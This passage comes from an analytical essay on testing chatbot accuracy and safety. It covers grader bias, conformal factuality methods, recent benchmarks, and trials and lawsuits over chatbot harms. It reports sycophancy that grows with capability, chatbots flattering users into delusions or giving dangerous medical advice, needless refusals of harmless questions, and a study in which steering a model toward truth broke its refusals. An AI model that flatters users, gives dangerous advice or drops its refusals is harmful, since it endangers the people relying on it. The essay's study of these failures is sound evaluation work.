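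Testers who measure *c* and *f* once and reuse them for every chatbot may recommend the wrong one. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where those mistakes also depend on the chatbot. Suppose chatbot A has a true error rate of 2% and chatbot B has one of 3%. A phrases its answers unusually, so the grader wrongly flags 5% of its correct answers, compared with 3% of B's. A tester who uses 3% for both will calculate an error rate of 4.3% for A and 3% for B, and will recommend B even though it makes more errors.

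Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from a standard test, and other models graded the answers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.38 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. In one of the comparisons, the corrected result ranked the two models in the wrong order with apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the grader separately on each model's answers before trusting a comparison.

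Human graders need an answer key too. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That assumption can hold for doses, which a pharmacist can check against the NHS table. Agreement is harder to reach on whether a reply about liver damage is harmful, and if graders disagree, the formula corrects the model's verdicts towards a disputed human verdict.

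### Answers that go out of date

A chatbot that refuses to help a poisoner will still be right to refuse next year, but a dose it states correctly today could become wrong if the NHS revises its dosing table. The chatbot would then give wrong answers without having changed, and a tester using last year's answer key wouldn't notice.

But safety results also go out of date, because someone may publish a new way to get past a chatbot's refusals the day after it passes a test. A truthfulness tester can check whether a reference answer has changed, whereas a safety tester can't look up attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

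Truth testers can deal with much of this by giving every reference answer a date and a source, and by repeating the test when the source changes. They also have to repeat it when the developer updates the chatbot. Liang suggests recording the versions of the questions and the system in every release report. He also proposes turning any failure that users discover into a permanent test question, which would stop the same mistake from returning unnoticed. He offers no experiment to show how well this works.

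This works for facts that change at known times, such as official doses and tax rates, but not for breaking news, where the reference answer may be wrong by the time the grader uses it.

### What conformal methods guarantee

All the tests so far estimate how often a chatbot goes wrong, and leave its answers as they are. Conformal methods instead remove doubtful claims from each answer until the rest meet a target for accuracy. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a version for factual claims that works with any language model. With 99 sample questions and a target of 90%, it goes as follows:

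1. The model answers the 99 questions. The tester splits each answer into separate claims and marks each claim true or false.
2. A program scores every claim for confidence.
3. For each answer, the tester finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims.
4. The tester puts the 99 cut-offs in order and chooses the 90th.
5. When a user asks a new question, the system deletes every claim in its answer that scores below this cut-off.

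If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. On average, then, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on answers from GPT-4. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, and most of the original claims remained.

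The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or how good the confidence scores are, although poor scores cause the system to delete more true claims. It does require an oracle, a person or system that decides whether each sample claim follows from the reference material. The guarantee covers only agreement with that material, so a claim that matches an error in the dose table can still pass.

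The method counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. A strict target also requires a large sample. To guarantee no more than one bad answer in 10,000, the tester needs at least 9,999 graded answers. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by deleting everything.

A guarantee about average accuracy may also fail the people who most need correct answers. Suppose 95% of parents ask about ordinary doses and 5% ask what to do after an overdose. If 93% of the answers about ordinary doses are free of errors but only 33% of those about overdoses are, 90% of all answers are still free of errors. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) warn that performance could be systematically worse on the questions that matter most for safety. They offer guarantees for groups of questions that the tester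 names in advance, such as those about overdoses, but an exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions.

Cherian and colleagues also show that a high target can remove most of an answer. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, the earlier method, with a target of 90%, deleted nearly the whole answer. Their own method lowered the target to 63% and kept almost everything. In their tests on medical questions, the system attached a probability between 50% and 85% to its answers, and those probabilities were about right. This information is useful, but 63% is probably too low for most parents deciding how much medicine to give a child.

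The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that new questions resemble the sample. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, and fell a long way for mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims in the sample brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, which is another way to count refusals.

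Researchers are trying to relax this assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to sample questions that resemble the new ones. When the subject changed on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this method stayed closer to its target than the standard method did.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that having to estimate such weights can make certification much harder. Its certificate guarantees both a limit on wrong answers and a minimum share of questions answered. Of 1,024 simulated settings, the method could certify 583 when given the exact difference between the new questions and the sample, but only eight when it had to estimate that difference. It issued no false certificates in either case. In a test on real data, with the sample drawn from one set of reading questions and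 the new questions from a set about news articles, it did not issue a certificate. A regulator should probably prefer that to a guarantee that doesn't hold, but it means that most systems would go without a certificate.

### When truth is testable

These difficulties are manageable under four conditions, and a children's medicine chatbot could meet all of them.

- **A narrow domain.** The chatbot answers questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen for children and sends everything else to a pharmacist. A tester can then list the ages, products and strengths that matter.
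- **A fixed use.** Parents in Britain ask it for doses, and the tester draws questions from what such parents really type, including the ones who forget to mention the bottle. If a hospital later wants to use it on a ward, somebody has to test it again.
- **Dated reference answers.** Each answer in the key has a source and a date, and the certificate lapses when the source changes.
- **Severity weights.** The tester counts a dangerous error as worse than a harmless one. Suppose half a dose costs 1 point and a double dose costs 20. A chatbot that gives 20 half doses in 1,000 answers loses 20 points, while one that gives five double doses loses 100, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes.

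The tester would also set a minimum share of questions that the chatbot has to answer.

A general chatbot meets these conditions only one subject at a time. Testers could certify that it gives correct British paracetamol doses this year, but that would not be evidence that its advice on antibiotics or tenancy law is correct.

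## What accuracy tests show, and whether better models fix the problem by themselves

Developers compete on accuracy, and their models have become more accurate. If this continues, a public tester who checks drug doses or voting rules may be measuring a problem that is going away anyway. Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support this argument. The best models now get nearly all easy questions right, but they still make mistakes with particular wordings, pictures and recently changed facts.

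### Easy questions asked again and again

In November 2026 a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools.

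Kelly and colleagues report two main scores. The single-attempt score (pass@1) is the share of attempts that are right. The family score (family pass^4) is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. To estimate it, they work out how likely it is that four attempts picked at random from the six are all right. If *c* of the six are right, that chance is:

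C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The chance is 1 if all six attempts are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and gets the fourth wrong once in six attempts. It is right in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but its score for that family is 33%.

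The results for six of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Single attempt | Same question right four times | Whole family right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

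The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Small differences in single-attempt scores became large differences in family scores. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families.

The family score would be much lower if errors fell at random. With 97.8% accuracy and independent errors, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 16 answers right in a row only 70% of the time. It did better because nearly all its errors were on about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got right only sometimes, and these are the only errors that asking again can expose. The other half came from questions that a model never got right.

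Scores on individual questions suggest that even the top five models have no reliable way to answer 2% or 3% of the questions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the best ones solved every family of questions at least once. That is weaker evidence, because a family counts as solved if a model gives one right answer in 16 attempts. A model could fail three of the four questions in a family every time and still pass.

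More than half of the questions include an image, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading one. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on those with images. Reading text in images, which people find easy, was one of the models' weaker skills. This matters for the painkiller chatbot because a parent may well send a photograph of the bottle instead of typing the medicine's strength.

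Two smaller groups of errors also have counterparts in medicine. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, such as giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. A chatbot making this mistake about medicines might give a parent the usual dose for the usual bottle, even though the parent had mentioned a different one. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an answer is nearly right when the question is about coffee mugs, but in a dosing answer the wrong element could be the strength of the liquid.

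Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they did much better on the other three. A customer who switched suppliers because of that error would probably have encountered it again.

These figures don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had failed, and few of the questions test factual recall. People working alone, without a calculator or other tools, got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human family score to compare with the models'.

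### One model behind two interfaces

Testers usually send their questions through an API, a channel that lets one program use another. Most of the public uses a website or an app, where the company adds its own hidden instructions, filters and search tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the results. They put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, which was then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They asked each question three times in each of four set-ups: the website and the API, each with and without web search.

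The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. The share of right answers, in per cent, was:

| Set-up | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9 | 88.5 |
| Website, no search | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| API with search | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| Website with search | 75.9 | 84.4 |

On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website without search but less accurate with it, so a tester who used only the API would have misjudged the website's accuracy in both settings. On BBQ, the differences between the two were small enough to be due to chance.

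Search lowered accuracy in every case, even though developers add it partly to make answers more accurate. These questions mostly require judgement about a described situation, which a web page is unlikely to help with. Search may still help with questions about last week's news or this year's tax rates, which neither test covers.

The answers also varied in ways that are not visible in the averages. On BBQ, the website with search gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the questions over three attempts. Only about 4% of the web pages the model cited were common to both interfaces. The model refused to answer only six times in the study, on four questions, and it refused three of those questions in only one of three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Six refusals are too few to show how often that happens, but the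 argument applies to testing dangerous requests as much as to testing accuracy.

The study covers one company and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the exact gaps probably no longer apply. Testers should still examine the product people use, and a certificate should name the interface and the search setting. If a pharmacy chain tested its dosing assistant through an API and then launched it on a website with search, the test would have covered a different product.

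### Questions about public services and the news

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tests chatbots on questions closer to those that people ask. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which came out in October 2026, is the first report from the project. It covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against five criteria:

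- **factuality**, meaning accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence;
- **transparency** about sources, uncertainty and the chatbot's own limits;
- **timeliness**, which includes recognising that information may be out of date;
- **consistency** over time and across different wordings;
- **civic responsibility**, such as balance on questions that matter to democracy.

The list combines tests that the opposing sides would separate. Factuality is ordinary accuracy, transparency is close to what supporters of honesty testing want, and consistency is a form of reliability.

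The chatbots answered many questions accurately and dependably, and none of them repeated the main false claims behind some of the most sensitive subjects. They did worse when the right answer had changed, sometimes presenting an old figure or policy as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, telling someone in Cardiff to expect England's prescription charge would be wrong, because prescriptions are free in Wales.

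These errors are hard for a user to notice because the answer was true last year, or is true for most of the British population, and the chatbot's source may be genuine. They are easier to fix than many errors because the government publishes the current rule, but publication alone isn't enough. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims spreading online. The models made dozens of major errors, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, and some gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published a correction.

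The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, also tested models on government services and found that the quality of answers varied greatly in every model. That is a serious weakness for someone asking about capital gains tax. Giving the models examples to follow, a common way to improve answers, made them less accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that smaller, cheaper models did about as well as larger ones in many cases.

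News is harder still because facts can change within a day. In a BBC study described in Tech.co's *Study*, about half of the chatbots' answers about news had significant problems. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister after he had lost the election, and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister long after she had left office. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then coordinated a larger study to see whether the assistants had improved and whether the faults were widespread. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found that all four routinely misrepresented the news. EBU deputy director general Jean Philip De Tender called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual", DW reported.

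A more recent test found large differences between companies. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports on answers about current affairs, including subjects relevant to voters before the US midterm elections. About 30% of the answers contained at least one checkable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The share was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality, so good sources evidently don't guarantee an accurate summary.

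This way of counting penalises long answers. If a chatbot makes 20 factual claims in each answer and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being right, about a third of its answers will contain an error. A rival with the same accuracy per claim that makes only five claims will have an error in about 10% of its answers. Part of the gap between the companies could therefore reflect how much their models write. The errors also vary in seriousness, from a wrong date for a speech, which rarely matters, to a wrong date for voter registration, which can stop somebody from voting.

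Chatbots can also mislead people with answers that would pass an accuracy test. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots had their facts right but made conspiracy theories look more respectable because they failed on context and judgement.

### Whether truthfulness tests only measure capability

The argument that better models will fix accuracy has some statistical support. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They worried that a company could train a larger model, get better scores on these tests, and advertise the ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

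Their method has three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. That sum is the model's capability score.
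3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse.

The second step works only if models that do well on one test of ability usually do well on the others. The 26 chat models showed this pattern, with the capability score accounting for about 71% of the variation among them.

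Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability. The average correlation between two tests of general ability was lower, at 67.5%. TruthfulQA scores therefore largely measured how capable these models were. The scores correlated just as strongly with the computing power used in training, at 83.1%.

Other tests gave very different results. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, so the correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy was −66.8%. For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards being right as well as being suitably confident. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A regulator who used the Brier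 score to compare how well models state their uncertainty would mostly be testing accuracy again.

These results come from older models, of the Llama 3 generation and earlier. The MASK study fits the same pattern, since larger models in early 2025 were more accurate but no more honest. Both suggest that building more capable models will improve accuracy but leave flattery and dishonesty unchanged or make them worse. This gives some support to those who would test honesty instead of truth.

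The correlation between capability and accuracy is a weaker argument against testing accuracy than it first appears, because it doesn't show how accurate the best model is. Suppose three chatbots recommend dangerous doses for children in 10%, 5% and 1% of their answers, and the more capable ones make fewer errors. Ranking them by capability or by accuracy would give the same order, but the best chatbot would still recommend a dangerous dose in one answer out of a hundred.

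Ren and colleagues were also addressing a different question, which was what safety researchers should work on. If accuracy improves as a by-product of ordinary development, it makes sense for those researchers to work on something else. A tester who certifies products still has to check each one, just as a car has to pass its own crash test even though expensive cars might do better on average.

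### How far improvement without regulation goes

Recent gains in accuracy are large. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% of single attempts right and Fable 5.2 got 93.4%, so the error rate fell by more than half. The family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. OpenAI's best model also improved its family score, from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI laws of California and New York can't explain these gains because they set no standard for the accuracy of answers. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, as supporters of a narrow scope say.

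But many people don't use the best model, or use it with less reasoning than it can do. GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model from the same company as GPT-6.2 Astra, had a family score of 25.6%. Developers can also limit how much a model reasons before it answers, which saves time and money. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from very high to low reasoning effort, its family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. If a company buys the cheapest adequate model for customer service, its customers may not get the accuracy that the developer advertises.

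More reasoning doesn't fix every kind of error, either. For Gemini 4 Carbon, higher reasoning effort raised its score on mathematics and similar tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If the painkiller chatbot misreads a photograph of the label, reasoning for longer about the dose probably won't help.

Reliability may also lag behind accuracy. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents' consistency between attempts and resistance to small changes in the task improved more slowly than their accuracy. Kelly and colleagues' own results are more encouraging, since newer models in a series usually had much better family scores.

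Measures of chatbots' news accuracy have shown both improvement and decline. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers on controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. Developers had released more capable models in the meantime. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that models know less, because a chatbot that stops refusing questions about the news can give more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A test that counts only repeated falsehoods will still record a decline.

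A year later the results were better, at least for propaganda. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported for NPR that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the example of a monastery in Kyiv that Russia shelled. Accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, but when the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the falsehood.

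The two NewsGuard results don't establish a trend, because they used different questions and different groups of chatbots. They do show that accuracy can differ between AI products at the same time. In August 2026, someone who typed the same question into a chatbot and a search engine could have received a correction from the chatbot and a falsehood from the search engine's AI summary.

The gap between 9% and 43% on NewsBench is also unlikely to come from general ability alone, since all four companies build leading models. How each company trains its model and connects it to news sources presumably matters too, and a company can neglect either. Total harm also depends on how much people use the model. If a developer halves its error rate while the number of questions triples, the number of wrong answers still rises by half.

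Opponents of regulation can answer much of this by pointing out that Full Fact, NewsGuard and Forum AI published their results though no law required the tests, and that buyers who read them can avoid the worst products. Such public tests weaken the objection that users can't see errors for themselves. But they reach only people who look them up, and cover only the subjects the testers could afford to test. For example, a parent couldn't tell from the results of Full Fact's first 22 questions whether a pharmacy's chatbot gets doses right.

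These studies show that accuracy can improve without regulation, though unevenly. None of them compares developers who face an accuracy rule with developers who don't, so they can't show whether a rule would have sped up the improvement.

### When a more truthful model refuses less

Improving a model's accuracy may make it less safe in other ways. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that making a small model more truthful could also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests.

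They worked with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to making things up. They then pushed the activations the opposite way and measured two things: how many TruthfulQA questions the model got right, and how often it gave a harmful reply to the requests in AdvBench. The results, in per cent, were:

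| Strength of the push towards truth | Right on TruthfulQA | Harmful replies on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 |

A small adjustment toward truthfulness had little effect, good or bad. When the adjustment was large enough to make the model clearly more truthful, the model complied with a quarter or more of the dangerous requests. Two methods that other researchers had designed to make models more truthful also made this model easier to misuse.

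Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw on. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them reduced both. When the researchers suppressed 20 of these heads directly, the model gave many more harmful replies.

Training on harmless material had a similar side effect. After ordinary training on common-sense questions, the model gave harmful replies to 9.2% of the AdvBench requests, up from 0.8%. Mahmoud and colleagues then tried a method that identifies the features involved in refusing and prevents training from altering them. With it, the model gave harmful replies to only 0.6% of the requests, while its accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 46% to 83%. A developer who knows to look for this trade-off can therefore avoid it, at least in a small model.

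The main experiments made crude changes to the internals of one small model, and changes strong enough to break its refusals may have damaged it in other ways. Developers can also reduce errors by letting a model reason for longer or look things up, and the study gives no evidence that those methods weaken refusals. Still, it shows that a model can become more accurate while its refusals weaken.

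A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of those on Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

Testers should therefore run accuracy and refusal tests on the same version of a model and report the results separately. They should also repeat both tests after any update, even one meant to improve only accuracy or only refusals. If the pharmacy chain retrains its chatbot to get more doses right, a better dosing score is no evidence that the chatbot will still refuse to help someone poison a person.

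## Whether wrong answers cause the harm that safety law covers

A wrong answer injures somebody only if a person acts on it and the action does damage. Supporters of broad testing often cite error rates as if they were injury rates, while opponents take the small number of proven injuries as a sign that errors hardly matter.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong answers that people act on, and *h* the share of those actions that cause an injury. The injury rate per answer is then:

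*e* × *r* × *h*

Suppose the painkiller chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers, parents follow half of the wrong doses, and one in 200 children given a wrong dose is harmed. That makes 25 injuries per million answers. If an on-screen reminder got most parents to read the label, so that they followed only a tenth of the wrong doses, injuries would drop to 5 per million. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases, because it measures only the error rate, *e*.

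### The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers

The best evidence on how people use a model's answers to make decisions comes from a randomised trial that an Oxford-led team ran between August and October 2024. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes the trial.

Three doctors wrote ten stories about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until all three agreed on which of five options the person should choose, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each story. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per story. The control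 group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person handled up to two stories, choosing one of the five options and naming the conditions behind the choice, until every group had produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the stories directly to the models. The results for the models, in per cent, were:

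| Model | Chose the right option, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one and was also more likely to name the serious conditions the doctors had flagged. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

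Some of the model's knowledge didn't reach users because they left out information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The same problem arises when the parent doesn't say which bottle she has.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but fewer than 35% of its users included one in their final answer, so roughly half the people who received a useful suggestion didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

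The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete US telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching story. Replacing the participants with a second language model also failed to predict the results. The simulated patients chose the right option 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time,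 and their results on conditions were unrelated to those of real people.

A high accuracy score therefore doesn't establish that the public can use a system safely. A tester who gave the stories to Llama 3 alone would have recorded 99.2% accuracy in identifying conditions and missed everything that went wrong when people used it. The Oxford Internet Institute, where much of the team works, compares the testing it wants to clinical trials for new medicines. Such testing need not be very expensive. The participants in this trial cost £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, though the doctors' time would have added to that.

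The trial doesn't show that chatbots make people's decisions worse, since chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as people using a search engine. Nobody in the trial was really ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms better or worse than a paid volunteer does. The three models are also long out of date. Newer ones are more accurate and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users. The trial's percentages probably don't apply to today's chatbots. The finding that exam scores didn't predict what users would do is the most likely to last, and developers can test it by repeating the trial.

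### A trial with clinicians and real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that measured outcomes for patients. The trial involved 16 clinics and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors. About half had help from a language model in the electronic record system, and the rest used the same system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

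There were failures for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the model.

The model must sometimes have been wrong, but it didn't noticeably hurt patients when a clinician examined them and could ignore it. That is reassuring about this arrangement, though it is little evidence about a parent alone with a phone. The result also shows that researchers can measure injuries directly.

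### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are also trained users, and some have relied on chatbot errors they could have caught in minutes. A chatbot asked for precedents may invent cases with realistic names, dates and quotations, and the lawyer then cites them to a judge.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI lists some of the penalties lawyers have faced for misusing AI. Courts fined a California lawyer $10,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a New York lawyer $5,000 for something similar. A Florida lawyer had to pay $1,000 and stop working on the case. Mark Klingensmith, then chief judge of a Florida appeals court, raised the problem in 2024 and has since said that the number of filings containing AI misuse has grown.

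Court filings that cite cases invented by AI are unusually clear evidence that people rely on wrong answers. A lawyer gains nothing by citing a case she knows is fictional, because the other side can look it up, so each filing shows that a professional trusted a wrong answer enough to include it in a document she signed. The filings can't show what share of lawyers given a false citation relied on it, because nobody knows how many checked the citation and deleted it before filing.

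When lawyers rely on wrong answers, the damage is mostly lost money, harmed reputations and wasted court time. A client may also lose a case, which can matter a great deal in a dispute over custody or deportation. These harms still differ from the ones that safety legislation usually covers, and courts have dealt with them by punishing the lawyers, who have a professional duty to check. A parent buying a product has no such duty and usually can't check anything beyond the label.

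### Injuries that people attribute to wrong answers

Few injuries have been documented, and most of those are known through lawsuits. An exception is a 2025 case report in which doctors in Washington State described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to ChatGPT, its answer included bromide as a substitute. ChatGPT therefore probably gave him the same wrong answer, though the exact words are unknown.

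Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges all three links in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in California in July. He had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and had spent years seeing doctors who, he says, dismissed his symptoms. According to the complaint, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) told him that his condition wasn't yet serious and that he should stay in a recliner and move as little as possible. About two weeks later, in July 2025, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors thought immobility had probably caused.

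These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, an ordinary accuracy test might still have missed the problem. In October 2024, when Winters asked why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. He says such warnings became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal, and that the chatbot also flattered him and appealed to his faith. Asking one medical question in a fresh conversation tests only for answers like the one from October 2024, and finding the later behavior would take a test lasting hundreds of messages.

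### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, as Fischer (2026) reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The complaint runs together several kinds of harm that need different tests:

| What Florida alleges | Example | Would an answer key catch it? |
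|---|---|---|
| Unreliable information | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice | Yes |
| Dangerous medical advice | A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that kratom, a herbal drug, was safe to take with Xanax | Yes, if somebody thought to ask |
| Encouraging delusions | ChatGPT told a man who hadn't finished high school that he had broken modern cryptography | Only in part |
| Encouraging suicide | ChatGPT allegedly helped a 16-year-old to plan his death | No |
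| Helping with violence | ChatGPT explained how a handgun worked minutes before a mass shooting | No, because the explanation could be correct |

The delusion claims are the hardest to classify. ChatGPT's statements about cryptography were false, and so was its alleged assurance to another man that he wouldn't fall from a building if he truly believed he could fly. But the chatbot was building on the men's own ideas over weeks, and they weren't looking up facts. A model could answer every cryptography question on an exam correctly and still do this, so a test for sycophancy would come closer to measuring the problem.

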